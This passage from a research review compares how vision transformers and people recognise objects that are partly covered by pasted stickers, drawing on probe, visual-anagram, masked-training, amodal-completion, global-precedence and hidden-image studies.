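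probability of same object = σ(*x*ᵀ *W₁*ᵀ *W₂* *y* + *b*)

*W₁* and *W₂* are tables of learned numbers, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Most pairs of tokens come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Training | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images without labels or text | 90.2 |
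| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 84.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Image-text pairs | 82.9 |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstruction of hidden pixels | 76.3 |

DINOv2 learns mainly by producing matching outputs for different views of the same picture. MAE, the masked autoencoder, had by far the weakest signal, which counts somewhat against the idea that masked training teaches a network to represent a partly hidden object as a whole.

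To see whether the networks use this information, the researchers compared attention weights with the probe's scores in two middle layers of DINOv2. The correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20, but attention also serves other purposes. When the researchers shuffled the same-object part of the vectors among the tokens, a measure of how accurately the network's features could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. They didn't test classification or pictures with pasted content.

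One study tested DINOv2 on a picture of three red cars and a red boat. The model's middle layers separated the individual cars, but its later layers increasingly grouped them as one class. If the same happened in a sticker image, a late layer might group dog stickers from all over the picture, even though they came from unrelated photographs.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the same-object signal also falls roughly exponentially as two patches get further apart, then levels off above zero. The signal was weaker for large objects, but covering part of an object made no difference once Singal controlled for object size. So stickers might not stop a transformer from linking a visible fin to a visible tail. However, a lamp post in front of a car leaves many tokens that show only the car, whereas hundreds of small stickers cover part of nearly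 every token.

### Visual anagrams

These probes show what information a network contains. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* describes a test of whether networks use the arrangement of parts to name an object. The two pictures in each test pair are made from the same 16 square pieces in a 4 × 4 grid. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

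The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the model made one prediction for the canvas in its original order and another for the canvas with its squares rearranged, each with a different target object. The program put the second prediction back into the original order, added it to the first, and used the sum for the next step. This gradually produced squares that showed one object in the original order and the other when rearranged.

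The test has 72 pairs and nine possible answers, all of them animals. The researchers call the result the Configural Shape Score:

Configural Shape Score = (pairs in which the network names both animals correctly) ÷ (all pairs)

The test is strict because it requires both answers to be right. A network that adds up evidence from the pieces and ignores their order gives the same answer to both pictures, so it can get at most one right. Random guessing would get both right about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9).

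The table shows the results for some of the 86 networks.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Configural Shape Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | – | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4 | 2.8 |

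SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but their scores differ by 54 points. With 72 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Attention alone doesn't make a network use the whole picture. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, though, because the two networks also learned from different images.

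The score somewhat exaggerates differences between networks because it counts a pair only when the network recognises both pictures. If a network's two answers in each pair were independent, a score of 77.8% would mean it recognised about 88% of individual pictures, and the label-trained transformer's 23.6% would mean about 49%.

Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, and a network might have recognised the animals from small features along those edges. The BagNets' results rule this out, because these networks process only small patches, including those along the edges, and still scored close to chance.

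In the same test, people saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of visual noise, and chose among nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score.

### Blocking attention between distant tokens

To find out how DINOv2 solves the anagrams, the researchers restricted attention in selected layers of the trained network. In one condition, each image token could attend only to tokens within one or two steps on the grid, and in the other, only to tokens further away. The extra token that carries the class could always attend to the whole image.

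Restricting attention in the middle layers to nearby patches severely reduced DINOv2's score, while the same restriction did less harm in early and late layers. Blocking attention to nearby patches instead made little or no difference. The label-trained ViT-B/16, which scored poorly on the anagrams, was also less sensitive to the loss of long-range attention. This suggests that DINOv2's middle layers combine information from across the picture much more than ViT-B/16's do.

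The sizes fit this interpretation. An anagram piece is 64 pixels wide and a DINOv2 token is 14, so each piece is about 4.6 tokens wide. A token limited to two steps gets most of its information from its own piece and only a little from the next.

However, the two conditions block very different numbers of tokens. DINOv2 divides the picture into 256 tokens, and a token away from the border has only 13 within two steps, counting itself. For such a token, the near-only condition blocks 243 tokens and the far-only condition blocks 13. Some of the damage in the near-only condition could come from the number of tokens blocked rather than their distance. A fairer comparison would let each token attend to 13 randomly chosen distant tokens.

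A second analysis doesn't have this problem. The researchers measured how similar a network's internal vectors were for two pictures with the same pieces but different animals, and for two with different pieces but the same animal. In EVA-CLIP, shared pieces mattered most in the early layers. Just past the middle, the animal began to matter, and by the end the shared pieces had no effect. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar even in the last layers. Across all the networks, the Configural Shape Score correlated at 0.80 with the influence of the animal in the last layer and at −0.70 with the influence of the pieces.

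The anagram test doesn't measure whether a network can ignore a sticker, such as a scrap of dog fur pasted on a fish. Every piece of an anagram belongs to the animal, so the network has to use them all, whereas with stickers it has to work out which pieces to leave out. A network that has stopped responding to what a piece looks like by itself may therefore still be misled by a sticker.

### Training for shape bias does little

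The anagram researchers also tested three methods for making classifiers prefer shape over texture. The first was training on repainted photographs, as in the experiments with the elephant-skinned cat. The second was training on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The third, called Top-K, was keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. All three increased the preference for shape but barely changed the Configural Shape Score, if at all.

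Across the 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. One reason they differ is that a preference for shape can rise because less texture is available. When the researchers removed the conflicting texture from around the object in the test images, ordinary networks' preference for shape rose about as much as it would have with training on repainted photographs, even though the networks themselves were unchanged. The decisions of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs still depended on small, richly textured fragments.

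Making a network less dependent on texture is therefore unlikely to be enough for it to handle stickers. It might reduce the influence of dog fur, but the network would still need to connect the visible parts of the fish.

### Masked training and sensitivity to layout

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, reached a more favourable view of masked training using a different test, called DiSRT. Each trial shows an ordinary photograph and two scrambled versions of it. A program makes each scrambled version by adjusting random noise until its feature statistics, computed by a trained network over all positions, match those of the photograph. This keeps many local patterns but loses the layout.

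The network doesn't have to name anything. The researchers take its final feature vector *F* for each picture and calculate how far each picture is from the other two:

distance of picture *i* = average over the other two pictures *j* of [1 − cosine similarity of *F(i)* and *F(j)*]

The picture with the largest distance counts as the network's choice. The correct choice is the original photograph, which random guessing would pick a third of the time.

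For comparison, 32 people completed 16,800 trials. They saw the three pictures for 0.8 seconds and had another 1.2 seconds to pick the odd one out. Every ten ordinary trials were followed by one that showed a photograph, its mirror image and a scrambled picture, where the scrambled picture was the correct answer. This discouraged people from always looking for the intact photograph.

Most networks trained on labels scored below people. Masked autoencoders and CLIP networks scored much higher, and some outscored people. Masked training also helped ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. A masked transformer with about 600 million weights outscored a CLIP transformer with 1.8 billion, so training mattered more than size in that comparison.

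Further training on ImageNet labels lowered the scores again, whichever method had come first. The EVA and BEiT-v2 networks in LAION-C all had such training after their masked training, so they may have lost some of whatever sensitivity to layout they had gained.

Top-K restored much of the sensitivity. A ConvNeXt trained first with masking and then with labels rose from 69.8% to 94.6%, and an older ConvNeXt trained without masking rose from 62.1% to 88.1%. But Top-K had no effect on the anagram score. DINOv2 is also among the best networks on anagrams but scored well below masked autoencoders and CLIP on DiSRT. These differences mean the two tests can't both be measuring one general ability to use the whole image.

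Networks may be able to solve DiSRT without using layout. The scrambled pictures come from the same program, so they may share small flaws that the photograph lacks. The program also ran for 10 steps instead of 100 to save time, which could have left more of these flaws. A network trained to reconstruct pixels might detect them. The early layers of label-trained transformers scored almost 100%, which also seems to suggest that the task doesn't require layout, although attention could have given those layers some information about it. The anagram test avoids this problem because both pictures have the same pieces and the network has to classify what they form.

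### Few tokens escape the stickers

Attention can relate only the tokens it receives, and most of them contain part of a sticker. The earlier estimate of about 28 sticker-free tokens at level 1 and 4 at level 2, for a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel tokens, did not account for the image's edges.

If the program keeps every sticker inside the frame, a sticker has 209 × 209 = 43,681 possible positions, and 961 of them touch any given token away from the border. At that rate, the number of untouched tokens is:

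clean tokens = 196 × (1 − 961/43,681)^*N*

This gives about 21 clean tokens out of 196 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and none at level 3. Stickers cover border tokens less often, and counting those tokens separately raises the totals to about 33, 8 and 1. The additional clean tokens are all at the edge of the picture, which is more likely to show water than fish.

A network with smaller tokens has more clean tokens. The larger networks in LAION-C take larger inputs, up to 560 pixels wide for EVA-G. If Li and colleagues enlarged each image to the input size given in the model's name, the stickers grew too, while the tokens stayed 14 pixels wide. A sticker would then be 16 pixels wide (1.1 tokens) at an input width of 224 pixels, 24 pixels wide (1.7 tokens) at 336, and 40 pixels wide (2.9 tokens) at 560.

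Enlarging an image makes more of the sticker edges fall between tokens instead of inside them, though it adds no information. The table shows the calculated share of clean tokens away from the border at level 2, and accuracy on Stickers and Mosaic averaged over all five levels.

| Network | Main training before final tuning | Input width | Sticker width in tokens | Clean tokens at level 2 (%) | Stickers (%) | Mosaic (%) |
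|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | Masked | 560 | 2.9 | 12 | 53.4 | 48.8 |
| BEiT-v2-L | Masked | 224 | 1.0 | 1 | 43.8 | 52.4 |
| EVA02-L | Masked | 448 | 2.3 | 11 | 40.6 | 53.6 |
| BEiT-v2-B | Masked | 224 | 1.0 | 1 | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| ViT-H | Image-text | 336 | 1.7 | 6 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| ViT-L | Image-text | 224 | 1.1 | 2 | 22.4 | 52.6 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel tokens | Image-text | 384 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 36.8 |
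| ViT-B, 16-pixel tokens | Labels | 224 | 1.0 | 1 | 17.6 | 46.4 |

A transformer doesn't need many clean, sticker-free tokens to classify an image correctly. At level 3, ViT-H should have only about 12 of them out of 576, nearly all along the edge of the picture, yet after training on the distortions it classified 63.7% of the images correctly. It probably got much of its information from tokens that showed part of a sticker and part of the photograph. Attention weights each token as a whole, so it can't exclude only the sticker part of a mixed token. The network has to separate the two parts in the token's features, and learning to do this may be a large part of what it gained from training on the distorted images.

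### Why EVA and BEiT lead

The four networks with masked training have the four highest sticker scores of the 16 classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest that masked training is the reason, but EVA-G also has the largest input and is a very large network, so either of those could be responsible.

Input size can't be the main reason some models score higher. BEiT-v2-L has about the smallest share of clean tokens in the table, yet it scores 3 points higher than EVA02-L, which has nine times the share. Among the image-text networks, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H nearly triples the share of clean tokens and enlarges the network, but raises the score by only about 2 points.

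A larger network seems to help within one family. BEiT-v2-L scores 9 points higher than BEiT-v2-B, and the two models have the same input, tokens and kind of training. But BEiT-v2-B scores 10 points higher than the much larger ViT-H. Among the convolutional networks with image-text training, ConvNeXt-XXL scores 20.8%, while the much smaller ConvNeXt-B scores 23.2%.

The best evidence that masked training helps with sticker images comes from two base-size transformers. BEiT-v2-B and the label-trained ViT-B both take 224-pixel images, use 16-pixel tokens and get about 85.5% right on clean ImageNet photographs. On the sticker images, BEiT-v2-B gets 34.6% right and ViT-B gets 17.6%. Of the two large transformers with 224-pixel inputs, BEiT-v2-L gets 43.8% and the image-text ViT-L gets 22.4%. These comparisons control for size and input, but the training data and recipes differ.

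Data quantity probably doesn't explain EVA's lead, since EVA-G's masked training used about 30 million images, whereas ViT-H learned from about two billion image-text pairs. But EVA's masked training draws indirectly on image-text training, because EVA predicts the features that a CLIP network computes for the missing parts of an image rather than their pixels. BEiT-v2 predicts codes from another network that learned to imitate such features. Both models learn to infer meaningful content from an incomplete picture, which is closer to the sticker task than filling in pixels is. This could explain why they do well on stickers even though the original masked autoencoder had such a weak same-object signal.

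In masked training, the hidden squares line up with the tokens, and the network either doesn't receive them or gets the same placeholder for each, so it never has to detect which squares are false. A sticker looks like any other part of a photograph, so the network gets no signal that it doesn't belong. Masked training should therefore help more with missing information than with misleading content.

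The Mosaic scores support this distinction. Mosaic keeps only the photograph's colour layout, and EVA and BEiT-v2 don't lead on it, as they should if masked training had given them a better grasp of global structure. BEiT-v2-B scores 46.2% and the label-trained ViT-B 46.4%, while BEiT-v2-L scores 52.4% and the image-text ViT-L 52.6%. EVA-G, which leads on stickers, scores 48.8% on Mosaic, below ConvNeXt-XXL at 53.0%. Masked training probably helps on stickers by making models better at recognising a picture from scattered visible parts, with little or no improvement in how they use its layout.

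The doubtful scores in LAION-C weaken the case for masked training. Masked training should also help with Geometric Shapes, yet the two BEiT-v2 networks score below 12% there, while the label-trained ViT-B scores 42.4%. If the true sticker score of ViT-H, which had image-text training, is 45.4% instead of 24.6%, it beats three of the four masked networks, and the two groups no longer separate cleanly.

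The results on silhouettes also count against the idea that masked training makes recognition more human-like. Athreya and Malladi found that the original BEiT and MAE agreed least with people. BEiT gave the most common human answer for 33.8% of the silhouettes and MAE for 36.2%, compared with 66.2% for a label-trained ViT-B/16 and 71.3% for ResNet-50. BEiT and MAE had no further training on labels, so the results may not apply to the classifiers in LAION-C. A simple readout from BEiT's features counted the colours in scatterplots correctly 92.5% of the time, so the features were not poor in general, but information about an object's outline seems harder to extract from them.

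### Do anagram scores predict sticker scores?

A high Configural Shape Score doesn't necessarily mean that a network can classify images correctly despite stickers. Some image-text networks, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, are among the best on anagrams, but the image-text networks in LAION-C all score between 19% and 25% on stickers in the summary table. These are different networks, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do show that training on image-text pairs isn't enough to make a network accurate on stickers.

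No published study appears to have correlated the Configural Shape Score with sticker accuracy. Across the 86 networks in the anagram study, the score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images and 0.76 with a measure of how far a network relies on the object instead of its surroundings. Because of the second correlation, a comparison with sticker accuracy would be especially useful. If networks with high anagram scores also did best on stickers, that would count against the idea that the best sticker scores come mainly from scraps of the scene. If they did no better than other networks, the ability to use the arrangement of clean parts would seem separate from the ability to find the few real parts among hundreds of false ones.

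The comparison would take little work, since both tests use ordinary classifiers and many of the networks are publicly available. Researchers could also repeat the attention-blocking experiment on sticker images. If EVA-G gives stickers less weight by comparing distant parts of the picture, restricting attention in its middle layers to nearby tokens should lower its accuracy much more on stickered photographs than on clean ones. A limit of two steps would let each of the 1,600 tokens in an image attend to only 13, so the experiment would also need a control that blocks the same number of tokens chosen at random.

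## How people recognise covered objects

People and vision transformers both have to work out which visible pieces of a stickered fish belong together. People get a lot of practice at this because nearer objects hide parts of farther ones in almost every scene. Psychologists have studied several processes that help, though usually with one or a few covering objects rather than hundreds.

### Seeing an object continue behind its cover

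When a cat sits behind a fence post, people see one cat, not two halves. Psychologists call this amodal completion, which means perceiving a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever covers it. The viewer senses that the hidden part is there without seeing it.

A well-known demonstration in *Asking the what for question in auditory perception* (Bregman, 1981) uses fragments of the letter B. The fragments are hard to identify on a blank page, but people readily see whole letters when an ink blot fills the gaps. Viewers can then attribute the cut ends to the blot instead of treating them as part of each letter's shape, even though the blot gives no information about the missing parts.

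Later experiments with letters and outlines gave conflicting results on whether a visible cover helps recognition, so Johnson and Olshausen (2005) tested photographs in *The recognition of partially visible natural objects in the presence and absence of their occluders*. They placed coloured ovals in front of objects such as a violin. In the comparison version, they cut the same parts out of each object and put the ovals behind it, so the gaps looked like holes. The visible pieces of the object were identical in both versions.

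In the first experiment, 40 people read a word, saw a picture for 40 to 400 milliseconds and judged whether the two matched. When the two matched, people said so for 78.2% of the covered objects and 74.5% of the objects with holes. The cover made no difference when 15% of the object was missing, but clearly helped when 60% or 75% was missing. These figures leave out the trials in which word and picture didn't match, so part of the difference could be because people were more willing to say "yes" to covered objects.

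In a second experiment, 12 people saw each picture for 1.25 seconds without being given a word first. When 60% of the object was missing, they reported recognising 92.0% of covered objects and 80.0% of objects with holes, compared with 99.1% of complete objects. They were then shown a word to compare with the picture and made more mistakes after objects with holes, so excessive caution can't explain the lower recognition rate for those objects.

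The cover seems to help by changing how people interpret edges. The vision researchers Rensink and Enns asked people to search for a fragment among other shapes. A fragment that was normally easy to find became hard to find when people saw it as part of a covered shape that resembled its neighbours. They concluded that the visual system quickly links the regions on either side of the cover and removes the edge where object and cover meet, because that edge belongs to the cover.

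It is less clear which fragments the visual system links. Kellman and Shipley proposed that two contours join behind a cover if their extensions would meet at a right or obtuse angle, which allows a gentle bend but rules out a sharp reversal. Tse (1999), in *Complete mergeability and amodal completion*, argued that completion doesn't require contours that meet this rule. Gerbino (2020), in *Amodal Completion Revisited*, argues that completion also changes how the visible parts look, so the visual system doesn't simply add hidden parts to accurately perceived fragments.

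People can also recognise a covered object without mentally filling in its hidden parts. Johnson and Olshausen give the example of a tyre and a bumper, which are enough to suggest a car. A clue like this, visible between stickers, would help equally whether or not the viewer saw the stickers as lying in front of the object.

### What infants complete

Li and colleagues designed the Geometric Shapes distortion to test amodal completion and note that even infants show this ability. They cite Kellman and Spelke's *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), which tested four-month-olds with a rod whose middle was behind a block.

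Infants look less at a display they have seen repeatedly and longer at one that seems new. Kellman and Spelke showed each infant the rod and block until the infant's looking time had halved. They then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap where the block had been. If the infants had perceived one continuous rod, the two pieces should have seemed new.

| What the infants saw first | Extra looking at complete rod (seconds) | Extra looking at broken rod (seconds) |
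|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top end moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod standing still behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The infants treated the moving rod as one object. For half of them, the rod was actually two separate pieces, so only the visible ends could have suggested a complete rod. When the rod stood still, they showed no preference, even though its ends had the same colour and lined up. A further experiment suggested that they saw the still rod continue behind the block in some indefinite way, without seeing its two ends as connected.

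The pictures in LAION-C don't move, so the infant result is weak evidence about how people recognise the objects in them. Adults can see a partly covered object as whole even when it is still, but they also use alignment, colour and their knowledge of what things look like. Someone who knows what a cello looks like can perceive its shape when much of it is hidden.

### Joining fragments of an outline

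People can complete a partly covered object more easily if they can tell which pieces of edge belong to the same outline, an ability vision scientists call contour integration. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) measured this ability without covering anything. They reduced photographs of everyday things, such as a banana, a boot and a pair of binoculars, to scattered marks along their contours. Twenty-five people saw short lines that followed the contour, and another 25 saw dots. The number of marks ranged from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping.

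Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. People chose among 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The researchers also tested 1,038 models. They scored some directly from their ImageNet answers and trained a new final layer for all of them on 120 fragmented pictures. The table gives approximate accuracies calculated from the curves the researchers fitted to the results of people and ready-made models.

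| Marks shown (% of maximum) | People (%) | Models, original answers (%) | Models, new final layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 7 | 25 |
| 35 | 52 | 11 | 35 |
| 100 | 83 | 15 | 44 |

People gained far more than the models from each additional piece of contour, although the retrained models did about as well as people with the fewest marks. Both people and models were more accurate with lines than with dots. Lines show which way the contour runs at each point, which makes it easier to link one mark to the next.

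Lonnqvist and colleagues define "integration bias" as accuracy with lines minus accuracy with dots. Across the 1,038 models, the number of training images had a correlation of 0.59 with integration bias and 0.81 with overall accuracy on the fragmented pictures. Models therefore seem able to learn contour integration from enough data, without wiring designed for it, although the larger training sets may have differed in other ways.

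GPT-4o came close to human accuracy on these pictures with no extra training. Li and colleagues say that the same model fails to perceive global structure when it gets a sticker image wrong. If they are right, that failure probably doesn't come from a general inability to combine fragments. However, every piece in these pictures belonged to the object, as in the visual anagrams, so the test doesn't show whether the model can ignore pieces that don't belong.

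### Large letters made of small ones

Researchers have also studied whether people first perceive a large figure or the small figures that form it when the two differ. In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) built large letters out of small ones, such as a large H made of small S's. He used the same letters at both sizes so that the large and small letters were equally familiar and complex.

In one experiment, people heard the name of a letter, "H" or "S", and pressed a key to show which they had heard. Meanwhile, a large letter made of small letters flashed on a screen. People responded more slowly when the large letter conflicted with the spoken one, but the small letters had no significant effect. Afterwards, all but three people said they hadn't noticed that the large letters were made of smaller ones.

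In the next experiment, 14 people saw each figure for 40 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of dots. They named the large letter in some blocks and the small ones in others. The table shows their average response times in milliseconds. In the neutral condition, the level they were ignoring showed a rectangle instead of a letter.

| Task | Neutral | Both levels the same | Levels in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
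| Name the large letter | 462 | 471 | 477 |
| Name the small letters | 573 | 581 | 664 |

People named the large letter about 110 milliseconds faster than the small ones, even when the large and small letters were the same. A conflicting large letter slowed responses to the small ones by 83 milliseconds, while conflicting small letters slowed responses to the large one by only 6 milliseconds, which was not significant. Navon concluded that perception proceeds from the whole to the details, an idea known as global precedence. A later paper, *The forest revisited*, more cautiously proposes that global structure becomes available earlier, other things being equal, but that the analysis of details can begin before the global analysis is finished.

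If people processed sticker images as they do Navon's figures, they should tend to name the fish and have trouble attending to the stickers. But Navon's small letters are arranged to form the large one, whereas the stickers in LAION-C are placed at random and hide the larger picture. His figures are much closer to Mosaic images, on which the best student scored higher than every model.

### When the large figure loses its advantage

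*Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm* (Kimchi, 1992) reviews later experiments in which Navon's result weakened or reversed. One factor was the size of the figure. In one experiment, people found the large letter faster when it was less than about 7 degrees of visual angle wide, but found the small letters faster in larger figures. In another study, the switch came at about 10 degrees.

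The students in the LAION-C experiment saw much smaller pictures. Each sticker spanned about 0.35 degrees of visual angle and the whole image about 5 degrees, so the display size should have favoured the whole image over the stickers.

The limit of 7 to 10 degrees is partly due to where the letters fall in the eye. The strokes of a large letter lie far from the centre of gaze, where vision is less sharp, while some of the small letters lie near the centre. When researchers placed all the small figures around the edge of the large one, so that both were equally far from the centre, the large figure kept its advantage even at 17 degrees.

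The number and spacing of the small letters have less consistent effects. One study found that people responded faster to widely spaced small letters, but wide spacing also makes the large letter poorly formed. Kimchi concluded in 1992 that neither had a consistent effect independent of the shape and the task.

Her later review, *The perception of hierarchical structure* (Kimchi, 2015), gives a clearer role to the number and relative size of the elements together. In one experiment it describes, people saw a pattern for 40 to 690 milliseconds and then judged whether two new figures were the same. They responded faster when the new figures resembled what they had taken in from the pattern. People took in the overall shape before the elements when the pattern had many small elements, but took in the elements first when it had a few large ones.

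Kimchi suggests that this makes sense for recognising objects, because many small elements close together are likely to be the texture of one surface, while a few large ones are more likely to be separate objects or parts. A stickered picture has many small elements, so viewers might group the stickers into a single cluttered layer and largely ignore what each one shows. This is only a guess, because these experiments used similar elements arranged in a regular figure, while stickers vary in colour and content.

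People may also respond faster to the large letter because it is bigger, rather than because they are sensitive to arrangement. In an experiment that controlled for distance from the centre of gaze, people identified the large figure faster than a single figure the size of the small ones, which supports this explanation. Kimchi therefore separates a figure's level, large or small, from properties such as symmetry that depend on how its parts relate to each other. The visual anagrams described earlier test the use of such relations more directly than Navon's letters do.

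### What extra viewing time adds

The classifiers in LAION-C process an image in a single pass from input to answer. In the brain, signals also travel back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, and between neurons within a stage, which is called recurrent processing. This could help people recognise a covered object because a first guess, such as "fish", could change how earlier stages process an ambiguous grey patch.

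Researchers often study how people recognise covered objects by briefly showing a picture and then a mask, a burst of visual noise meant to interrupt further processing. In Johnson and Olshausen's first experiment, a mask followed each picture after 40, 100, 170, 270 or 400 milliseconds. People made more errors when the mask came sooner or when more of the object was missing. When both were true, accuracy fell further than the two separate effects would predict.

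This suggests that heavily covered objects need more processing time, as we would expect if recognising them depends on recurrent signals. But seeing the image for longer also gives a single forward pass more information, so the result doesn't prove that recurrence is necessary.

The benefit of a visible cover didn't depend measurably on viewing time and was already present at 40 milliseconds. Electrical activity at the scalp first differed between covered objects and objects with holes about 130 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Johnson and Olshausen also cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the first visual area of the cortex responded to hidden contours after about 100 milliseconds. Those neurons start responding to visible edges sooner, which leaves time for signals to return from later stages of visual processing.

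The students in LAION-C saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than six times the longest view in the masking experiment. That is enough time for recurrent processing and several eye movements between gaps. The students still got most of the sticker images wrong, so interrupted processing is unlikely to be the main reason for their errors. Navon's results are also less relevant here, because his displays lasted a fraction of a second, whereas the students had time to look at individual stickers.

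### Do these processes help with stickers?

A sticker has a straight, visible border, so a person can see it as a separate thing in front of the picture. As with the ink blot, this explains why the fish's outline stops at the border. However, it is less obvious which surface is in front with a sticker than with a blot. A blot is plain, so contours end only on the outside of its border, but a sticker also has contours inside it, which the program cut off at the border.

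The number of stickers is a bigger problem. Along a horizontal or vertical contour, a visible stretch lasts until the next sticker begins. If edge effects are ignored, its average length with *N* stickers is:

average visible stretch = 50,176 ÷ (16 × *N*) pixels

The average hidden stretch follows from this and the share of the image that the stickers cover.

| Level | Stickers pasted | Average visible stretch (pixels) | Average hidden stretch (pixels) |
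|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31 | 21 |
| 2 | 200 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 400 | 8 | 53 |
| 4 | 600 | 5 | more than 100 |

At level 1, the visible pieces of the fish's outline are longer than the gaps between them, so a person has a good chance of joining the pieces. At level 3, a typical piece is half a sticker width long and the next one is more than three sticker widths away, so many different outlines would fit the pieces equally well.

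At level 2, about 36% of the outline remains visible. In the contour experiment, people recognised about half the objects from a similar share of the marks, but those pictures contained no false edges. The visible sticker borders total about 5,000 pixels at level 1 and 8,000 at level 2. A round object that fills a quarter of the picture has an outline of about 400 pixels, of which about 240 remain visible at level 1 and 140 at level 2. A person therefore has to disregard more than 20 pixels of sticker border for every visible pixel of real outline at level 1, and more than 50 at level 2. The borders are probably easier to disregard because they are all straight and either horizontal or vertical.

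Li and colleagues measured only people's accuracy. They did not test whether people recognised the fish by mentally filling in the parts behind the stickers, by connecting visible pieces of its outline, or from a single distinctive part.

In an older experiment, researchers interrupted photographs of faces with horizontal bars and used a stereoscopic display to make the bars appear either in front of the face or behind it. People recognised the faces more easily when the bars were in front, although the visible pieces were the same. The same method could show how people recognise objects covered by stickers. If people recognised more objects when the stickers appeared in front of the photograph than behind it, they would be using depth to work out what continues behind the stickers. If depth made no difference, they would more likely be recognising the objects from separate scraps.

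## Blurring, shrinking and retraining as ways to restore the whole picture

If a model misses the fish because fine detail in the stickers outweighs the larger picture, removing fine detail should help. Blurring and shrinking both do this by averaging neighbouring pixels. Neither adds information, so if a model recognises an object only after blurring or shrinking, the original image must already have contained enough evidence. Nobody seems to have published this test for sticker images, but researchers have run it on pictures that hide a large, faint shape in a detailed scene.

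### Hidden words and objects

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduces HC-Bench, a set of 112 such pictures. For each one, an image generator drew an ordinary scene, such as a mountain lake, while a second network steered its light and dark areas to form a word or an object. Half the pictures hide words, in Latin or other scripts, and half hide objects such as a cat or Cologne cathedral. The researchers chose the strength of the steering so that the scene still looked natural but people could find the hidden content, more easily if they squinted or looked from a distance.

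Researchers tested 11 vision-language models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked directly whether a picture hid anything, no model found more than 2% of the words or 6% of the objects. A follow-up question that named the correct answer raised the best score only to 10.7%. Giving the models worked examples or telling them to zoom out or adjust the contrast barely helped. But when the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models recognised 91% to 100% of the hidden content.

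The hints probably failed because a prompt doesn't change the pixels. A person told to look from further away can step back, but a model without a tool for resizing images still gets the same picture. The researchers also tried changing the brightness and contrast of one picture, and the models still failed in nearly every case. Those changes keep the fine detail, so this result fits the idea that the detail is the problem.

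Li, Cai and Wang suggest that repetitive image tokens obscure the hidden shape. They counted about 1,000 nearly identical tokens for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one. But a smaller picture usually produces fewer tokens of every kind, so the count doesn't show that repetition caused the failure.

### Later tests found smaller gains

In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrank 84 of the same pictures and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. The table shows how much of the hidden content the model named.

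| Width of picture | Objects (%) | Words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 128 pixels | 17.9 | 46.4 |
| 85 pixels | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| 64 pixels | 28.6 | 50.0 |
| 40 pixels | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 32 pixels | 21.4 | 28.6 |

Shrinking still helped a lot, but in the earlier study an older model of the same size and family scored 96% on objects and 100% on words. Part of the gap in object scores comes from marking. Li, Cai and Wang accepted a general category, such as "face", while Liu and colleagues used a program that looked for the specific name. Marking can't explain the gap in word scores, because both studies required the right word. The earlier paper also gives only a range of sizes, so it is unclear whether each picture had one attempt or several. Its researchers chose that range by testing a single picture, which contained the hidden words "New York".

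Shrinking can also reduce recognition. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on all 112 pictures. It recognised 17.0% of them at full size but only 2.7% when shrunk to 64 pixels. They suggest that the shrunken pictures contained too little signal for this model's image network.

High scores on HC-Bench also don't show how often a model reports something that isn't there, because every picture in the benchmark hides something. Liu and colleagues checked this with 10,000 ordinary photographs. They told the model that each one contained a hidden animal or object but allowed it to answer "none". With the photographs shrunk to 40 pixels, the model named a hidden object in 10.5% of them.

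The researchers also made 6,000 new pictures, 1,000 of which hid faint outlines of objects. The model named 1.1% of these outlines at full size and 15.0% with the best blur they tried. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the hidden shape from the finished picture, and the model named 45.4% of the shapes from these reconstructions. The pictures therefore contained much more usable evidence about the hidden shape than blurring revealed.

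### Newer models, and what the shrinking changes

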